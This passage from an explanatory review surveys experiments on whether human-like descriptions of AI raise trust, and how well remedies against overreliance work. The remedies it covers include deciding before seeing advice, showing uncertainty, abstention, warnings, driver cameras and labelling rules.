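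Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) note in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* that users won't necessarily think of a system with a human-like design as human-like, while people do see happy or sad faces in car headlights. They interviewed 30 technology workers in groups and found competing ideas of what "humanlike" means, but did not test trust.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms for a system, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "decision support system", and no other information about it. People thought a system called "artificial intelligence" was more human-like than systems given most of the other terms, and more capable than those given several of them, including "algorithm". The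 term accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in how human-like people thought the system was and 18 per cent in how capable.

The same people then rated how the system would compare with a human at 13 tasks, including diagnosing illness, evaluating X-rays and assessing dangerous situations while driving. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, the average rating for every other term was within 0.14 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence", and the true differences are unlikely to exceed about 0.4. The task mattered much more. People rated the systems slightly above humans at assessing dangers on the road (about 3.2, where 3 means equal) and below them at medical diagnosis (about 2.6). Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human",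 which could have hidden an effect.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about either a human manager or a system described with one of six terms. The manager or system either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee. Participants rated their trust in the decision on a single seven-point question. They trusted the decision less when the system was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". Langer and colleagues call this an overall effect, but because of how they set up the analysis, it strictly applies only to the call-centre task. In the factory task, people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least.

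So the term that sounded most human-like did not gain the most trust. In the medical experiments, radiologists and patients also responded little, or slightly unfavourably, to advice labelled as coming from an AI.

But McDermott complained mostly about words like "understand", which Inie and colleagues come closer to testing. They invented eight pairs of products and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One used human-like language, such as verbs of thinking, deciding or telling, or biological metaphors like "neural", and the other avoided it. For each pair, participants saw a human-like description of one product, chosen at random, and a plain description of the other, and chose which product they would trust more. Of the 954 participants in two studies, 640 answered this question. They chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 per cent,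 which is not significantly different from chance (*p* = 0.14). The result was also 51 per cent when the question was which product would give its users better output.

The published counts, summed over both studies, also show how the wording affected choices within each pair. Each row of this table gives the share of people who chose the named product over its rival.

| Product and type | Product in plain words, rival in human-like words | Product in human-like words, rival in plain words |
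|---|---|---|
| IntelliTrade (recommendations) | 30% | 42% |
| Cameron (personal assistant) | 34% | 45% |
| Shoppr (shopping) | 79% | 81% |
| HaulIT (self-driving vehicle) | 58% | 58% |
| DermAI Scan (health diagnosis) | 52% | 52% |
| Lingua (tutor) | 52% | 51% |
| JurisDecide (legal) | 53% | 50% |
| AI Scan Guards (drones) | 56% | 49% |

Differences of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. The first two rows probably reflect a real effect, and the effect for IntelliTrade is worrying because the product deals with people's money. But the wording made no difference for the self-driving vehicles and the health tools, the two products in which overtrust could injure somebody. Participants seem to have thought mainly about what each product would do. One said they chose HaulIT because they trusted AI more "to transport goods than people".

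Because participants had to choose one product from each pair, the experiment can't show how much they trusted either. Some wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils. Participants also never used the products, so nobody knows whether those who chose IntelliTrade would have followed bad advice from it.

Words may also affect how people assign responsibility, which neither team asked about. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changes how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. If users also feel less responsible for supervising an agent, as the pasteurisation experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues weakly suggested, questions about trust wouldn't reveal it.

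### A car called Iris

The best-known experiment on human-like design, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some used the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter read out much the same script that Iris spoke. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that General Motors supported the research with a grant because carmakers wanted to know whether people would trust such cars.

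After a first drive, participants answered eight questions about trust. On a second drive, another car pulled out and hit them in an unavoidable crash. The researchers measured how much each participant's heart rate changed, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers counted a calmer reaction as a sign of trust.

On these measures combined, people trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car by 0.48 standard deviations (*p* = 0.02), a medium-sized effect. The effect was larger for bodily reactions, at 0.68. The difference in how much people said they trusted the car was about 0.3 standard deviations and was not significant (*p* = 0.14). It may be real, but groups of about 33 people are too small to establish a difference of that size.

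The two kinds of measure also gave different results for the plain self-driving car. People said they trusted it more than the ordinary car, by almost a full standard deviation, but they were no calmer when it crashed. Perhaps heart rate and startle don't measure trust in a car's driving very well. A friendly voice might calm people without changing their opinion of the steering, and a friendly passenger might calm them just as much.

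The experiment also provides almost no evidence about overreliance. Waytz and colleagues recorded how long participants looked away from the simulated road, which would have been the most useful measure for safety. But participants in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3 per cent of the time, which left little room for a difference in six minutes of driving under observation. Paying attention could not have prevented the crash, so participants who trusted Iris too much did no worse than those who didn't. Participants blamed Iris for the crash 0.44 standard deviations less than they blamed the plain car, although another driver had clearly caused it. If people are equally lenient when the car is at fault, they may be slower to learn from its mistakes.

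Human-like design has the best evidence of raising trust, at least for machines with a body or a voice, and that evidence comes from research on robots. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a robust positive effect of human-like features on trust in robots. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which perceived human-likeness was one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance. Compliance is a behaviour, so it is closer to reliance than anything measured in the experiments on descriptions.

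### What the system itself writes

Text chatbots have fewer features that can make them seem human. Reani and colleagues had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. They varied its picture (a computer or a photo of a man), its name (a code number or "David") and its writing style (distant and procedural, or friendly). The picture and name are matters of design, while the writing style is part of the system's own speech.

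Friendly writing made the adviser seem slightly more human-like, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo added 0.20 points, a borderline result. The name had no effect (0.007 points). None of the three significantly affected trust, whether that meant belief in the adviser's competence or warmth towards it.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-likeness increases trust, because participants who rated the adviser as more human-like also trusted it more. Ratings of human-likeness had a correlation of 0.39 with belief in the adviser's competence and 0.59 with its perceived warmth. But the experimenters didn't control how human-like each participant found the adviser, and someone who liked it for any reason may have rated it highly on every question.

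Even if the correlation of 0.39 between perceived human-likeness and belief in the adviser's competence were entirely causal, the wording would have a tiny effect on that belief. Friendly writing raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations, which would raise belief in the adviser's competence by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39). An experiment of this size could reliably detect an effect of about 0.16, so it could have missed one of 0.07, but a large effect is unlikely. People who found the adviser more human-like also thought its recommendation slightly riskier to follow (a correlation of 0.10).

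Causation could also run the other way, with good performance making a system seem human-like. Mao and colleagues tested a translation tool with no avatar, voice, personality or conversation. Their 306 participants saw translations of either simple stories or difficult literary and philosophical prose, next to the originals. Some translations were easy to read but left out more of the content, and others stayed closer to the source.

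For the simple stories, people rated the closer translations as better. They also trusted the tool that produced them more, and thought it was more intelligent and more capable of human-like understanding and planning. Nobody had changed any human-like feature, so the better work seems to have produced both the impression of a mind and the trust, which was reasonable. For the difficult prose, the closer translations again kept more of the content, but ratings and trust hardly differed, presumably because readers couldn't tell which translations were closer. Patients had the same difficulty with a chatbot's medical answers.

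More direct evidence on the effect of a system's own speech is limited and mixed. Reani and colleagues describe a study by Cohn and colleagues that varied a language model's wording and how its answers were delivered. People who perceived the model as more human-like thought its information was more accurate and the risk from misinformation lower. This finding again concerns what people said, not whether they acted on a wrong answer. A system's wording can also reduce trust, for example when it expresses uncertainty.

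### Did anyone follow worse advice?

Some researchers have measured whether people follow an AI's advice, but without varying the words used to describe the AI. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that Freire and colleagues review, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with emotions and feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to accept it. If the link is causal, "knows" and "understands" are riskier words than "feels", and a campaign against portraying chatbots as conscious would do little to reduce overreliance. But it may not be causal, because people who have had good answers from ChatGPT have reason both to think it knowledgeable and to take its advice.

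Shaw and Nave, whose work the same review covers, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. When the researchers made its advice faulty, people did worse than those with no assistant, and consulting it made them more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave didn't vary any human-like features, so it is unknown whether describing the assistant differently would have reduced this overreliance.

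None of these experiments both varied the wording and measured reliance on wrong advice. Those that varied only the wording measured opinions and choices. There is even less evidence about safety-critical uses. Langer and colleagues asked for opinions about driving and diagnosis, Inie and colleagues used imaginary vehicles and health tools, and Waytz and colleagues simulated a crash that supervision could not have prevented.

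The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people the same AI suggestions on the same medical images, plant an error, and tell one group that the system "understands" scans and another that it "scores" them. Suppose 25 per cent of people accepted the error after reading the plain description and 30 per cent did after reading the human-like one. With one planted error per person, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is twice as many as Reani and colleagues recruited, but fewer could be enough if each person saw several planted errors.

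## Measures tested against overreliance

Rewording a description takes little effort, but nobody has shown that it stops people from following an AI's wrong advice. Researchers have tested other remedies more directly, by making people answer before they see the AI's advice, showing them the system's uncertainty, and warning them about its errors. Carmakers have also installed cameras to check where drivers are looking. Most of these measures have reduced overreliance in at least one experiment, but several also made people reject good advice.

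### How a warning can do harm

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, and is therefore right in 855 + 40 = 895 cases. The hospital then warns its doctors about AI errors, and this doctor now accepts only 85 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. The doctor is then right in 765 + 50 = 815 cases, because the warning prevented 10 mistakes but caused 90.

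Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *g* the fall in acceptance of wrong answers and *l* the fall in acceptance of right ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, a remedy helps only when

*e* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *l*.

If an AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a measure prevents more mistakes than it causes only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than nine times as much as the rate for right ones. A smaller difference is enough if the prevented mistakes are more harmful. For example, a warning that prevented 10 mistakes and caused 90 would still be worthwhile if each prevented mistake would have done ten times as much harm as each one it caused. But many experiments make half of the AI's advice wrong, and at that rate almost any measure that makes people more suspicious looks good.

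### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people commit to an answer first, they have something to compare the AI's answer with. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of interrupting automatic acceptance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see it.

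The researchers pooled the results for these last three designs. People using them followed wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when the suggestion appeared immediately. When the suggestion was wrong, they were still much worse at spotting the right ingredient than people with no AI. Across all the meals, the designs brought no significant improvement, so people must have done somewhat worse when the suggestions were right. Participants also found the designs more complex to use.

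Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether deciding before seeing AI advice helps when used without other measures. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the advice was misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random. Trainees who decided first reproduced the wrong advice completely in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for those who saw the advice first.

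Neither experiment involved doctors or drivers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) came closer to clinical practice in *Who Goes First?*, where 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. The table gives the share of correct answers when people saw the advice immediately and, after the arrow, when they had to decide before seeing it. The last column shows how often the advice would have to be wrong for both approaches to produce equally many correct answers.

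| Experiment | Advice right | Advice wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (three designs pooled) | about 72% → 67% | 8% → 27% | about 21% |
| Yan | 66% → 65% | 37% → 54% | about 6% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (findings that radiologists seldom dispute) | 96% → 94% | 62% → 66% | about 33% |

The figures for right advice in the first row are derived from the published totals. The veterinary AI was wrong on only about 6 per cent of all findings. At that error rate, deciding first would have done slight harm, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI, changing their minds on only 5 per cent of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. Contrary to a common objection, deciding first did not measurably slow them down.

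Yan's result is the most encouraging, but the loss when the advice is right could be larger than the one point in the table, because the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points. If the true loss were that large, deciding before seeing the advice would help only where more than 40% of the advice was wrong, and nobody should use a system that is wrong that often.

### The same remedy with doctors

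The best clinical test so far gave a discouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60 per cent in the next ten, 50 per cent in the third ten and zero in the last ten. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their answer.

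Deciding first did not help overall. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. Their initial classifications had not become less accurate during the experiment, so they gave up correct answers after the AI contradicted them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system.

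This may explain why the trainee teachers did better. They could return to a written scenario and find the evidence that contradicted the advice, whereas a faint heart murmur is hard to be sure about even after hearing it again. An independent judgment probably protects people only when they have good reason to stand by it. The last block is also an unusual test, because the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different recording.

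*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, who are presumably among those who most need help.

People who decide before consulting an AI may also fail to use its good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4, without planting any errors. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who consulted it second scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75 per cent that physicians achieved with conventional resources. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter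 most to a patient, physicians who consulted the AI first scored about 9 points higher than those who consulted it second. The dermatologists who ignored most of the AI's good advice had also decided before seeing it.

Physicians in the second group pasted both the case and their own answers into a chat with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced it. A doctor may therefore mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion when it partly reflects the doctor's own answer. Sending the model only the case would avoid this.

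### Showing uncertainty

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice applies the same safeguard to every answer. Displaying the system's confidence could work better because it can lower trust in doubtful answers without affecting trust in the rest, but only if the stated confidence is accurate.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

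| AI's average stated confidence | Wrong advice misused | Right advice rejected | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | not reported as different | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | not reported as different | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in the AI's confidence scores, in either direction, reduced the benefit of having the AI by about 40 per cent. Only about a quarter of the people using the miscalibrated systems noticed the problem. A confidence score is a claim about the accuracy of a particular answer, and an inflated score misleads people much as a brochure that exaggerates the system's accuracy could.

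The placement of uncertainty information also matters with language models. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

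Shading uncertain words in red made people agree with the model more, perhaps because an answer with only a few red words looked as though somebody had checked the rest. Showing scores for each step made people less likely to search the internet or open the links provided, so they seem to have relied on the scores instead of doing the checking the scores were meant to encourage. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers used the model's real uncertainty estimates, which often show too much confidence in wrong answers, so more accurate estimates might have worked better.

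Expressing uncertainty in plain words has had more success. Microsoft recommends that AI systems use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", though it warns designers that measures against overreliance can backfire. In the experiment behind this advice, about 400 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half of the time. Those with AI help were right 64 per cent of the time when the AI expressed no doubt, and 73 per cent of the time when half of its answers began with a first-person hedge. They also agreed with the AI less often when it hedged this way. An impersonal version, "There is uncertainty, but…", did not produce a significant improvement.

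The experimenters had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check, since people reported more internet searches when an answer was hedged. But people with no AI were right 74 per cent of the time, mostly by searching the internet. The hedges therefore undid the damage from a very bad AI. With a good AI, random hedging might lead people to check answers that were already right, which would take time and perhaps make them less accurate.

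### An AI that declines to answer

A system could also withhold its least reliable predictions. This should be safe if doctors who get no prediction decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. For conditions where the AI's prediction was probably wrong, one group saw the prediction and another saw a message that the model "defers to you".

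| Decisions on those conditions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when the AI was wrong. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. Or the diagnoses on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the missing one. Either way, a safety feature caused an omission error. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so abstaining could still be worse than showing wrong predictions, despite the small gain in accuracy.

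The experiment also made withholding predictions look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which ones to withhold. About 89 per cent of the withheld predictions were wrong. Software in real use wouldn't have the diagnosis, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

### Warnings, training and seeing the system fail

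The easiest warning to add is a permanent line of text telling people to check the AI's answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with highlighting uncertain words and with giving hints instead of a direct answer. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with a language model's advice.

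All three measures mostly reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad, as the hospital warning did in the example above. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. A reader can find the flaw in an argument by going back over it, but can't check an estimate of 400 chickpeas by thinking harder. Hints made people better at sticking to their own right answers but significantly slower. Highlighting affected reliance least and made people like the system less.

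More specific warnings have the same weakness. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, participants learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and found out after each practice task whether it had been right. About three-quarters recognised the miscalibration, up from about a quarter. Participants misused the overconfident AI less, but they also rejected more of its right answers, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly. After learning that its confidence scores were inflated, they underestimated the accuracy of its answers.

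This experiment can't show whether seeing a system fail works better than being told that it can fail, because participants got both. Other evidence suggests that experience has the stronger effect. Drivers in one earlier study tended to forget limitations of adaptive cruise control that they had heard about but never encountered while driving. Physicians who took the 20-hour course on language models could still be misled by planted errors. Among the clinicians in the abstention experiment, those who had used decision-support software at work recovered fully when the AI abstained, while the others recovered only a quarter of what they had lost. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

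But people learn from a failure only if they recognise it. The physicians listening to heart sounds received ten wrong answers in a row, yet afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Their average trust had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0. Trainers who demonstrate a failure should therefore tell people immediately that the system was wrong and let them see why. They should also include successes in realistic proportions, or trainees may distrust a system that is usually right.

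### Cameras that watch the driver

Driver engagement systems make it unpleasant to stop supervising, whether or not the driver doubts the machine. A driver who looks away gets a warning, then a more insistent one, and may eventually lose the use of the system. Attentive drivers keep all the benefits of good steering, so this measure mostly avoids the usual trade-off, in which reducing reliance on wrong advice also reduces reliance on right advice. The exceptions are false alarms, which annoy attentive drivers, and lockouts, which take away a system that usually works.

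In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its first ratings of the safeguards in partly automated driving systems. It looked at whether a system monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its alerts escalate, and what happens if the driver doesn't respond. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The institute was rating design, and it had no evidence that cars with better ratings crash less.

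The institute also followed 14 people for a month as they got used to Autopilot. They learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but also how long they could do other things between reminders. The alerts changed their behaviour without necessarily making them more attentive. Drivers could similarly avoid Ford's camera-based alerts by glancing briefly at the road.

Lockouts have to last long enough to change how drivers behave, and Tesla's were too short to do that for George McGee before the Key Largo crash. But nobody has randomly assigned drivers to short and long lockouts and compared how well they watched the road. Carmakers could run this experiment with a software update, and it would be a far better test than counting crashes before and after a recall.

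### Labels and the law

A standard label could prevent some overtrust before anyone uses a system. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents in which a model's makers describe what it is for, how they tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A good card for Epic's first sepsis model would have included the share of alarms that were correct at a named hospital, along with the AUC.

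American law has adopted parts of this idea. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify. From January 2025, a separate federal rule required certified health-record products to give users standard information about the predictive models supplied with them, including their intended uses and any external validation results. The health department proposed dropping that requirement in December 2025.

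Evidence that clinicians read such labels, or decide differently after reading them, is very scarce. The heart-sound experiment comes closest to a test. All the participants were told that the AI's training data came from people aged 21 or under, and that in validation it had an accuracy of 96 per cent, a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent. The researchers took these figures from a published system, so this was a fairly good label. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it made matters worse by leading physicians to overestimate a system that was performing badly during the experiment, but they had no group without the label and so could not test this. A label describes a system's performance when it was tested, so readers can't tell from it whether the system has since failed.

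Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much (which the Act calls "automation bias"), interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. This was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-safety law, so Article 14 does not directly cover driver assistance.

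Experiments on warnings and training suggest that knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it. A person can be aware of the bias and still be unable to tell which answer is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. Their participants missed the first standard when the AI was working well, scoring 81 per cent with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, and missed the second when the AI was failing.

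They suggest that hospitals and developers take over part of the job, because they can look for faults across many patients at once. Suppose a hospital checks 50 of the AI's answers each month against later, more reliable tests. If the AI is 96 per cent accurate, the hospital should expect two errors, and if it is 60 per cent accurate, 20. An administrator comparing the error counts would see the difference immediately, even if every doctor on the ward had missed it.
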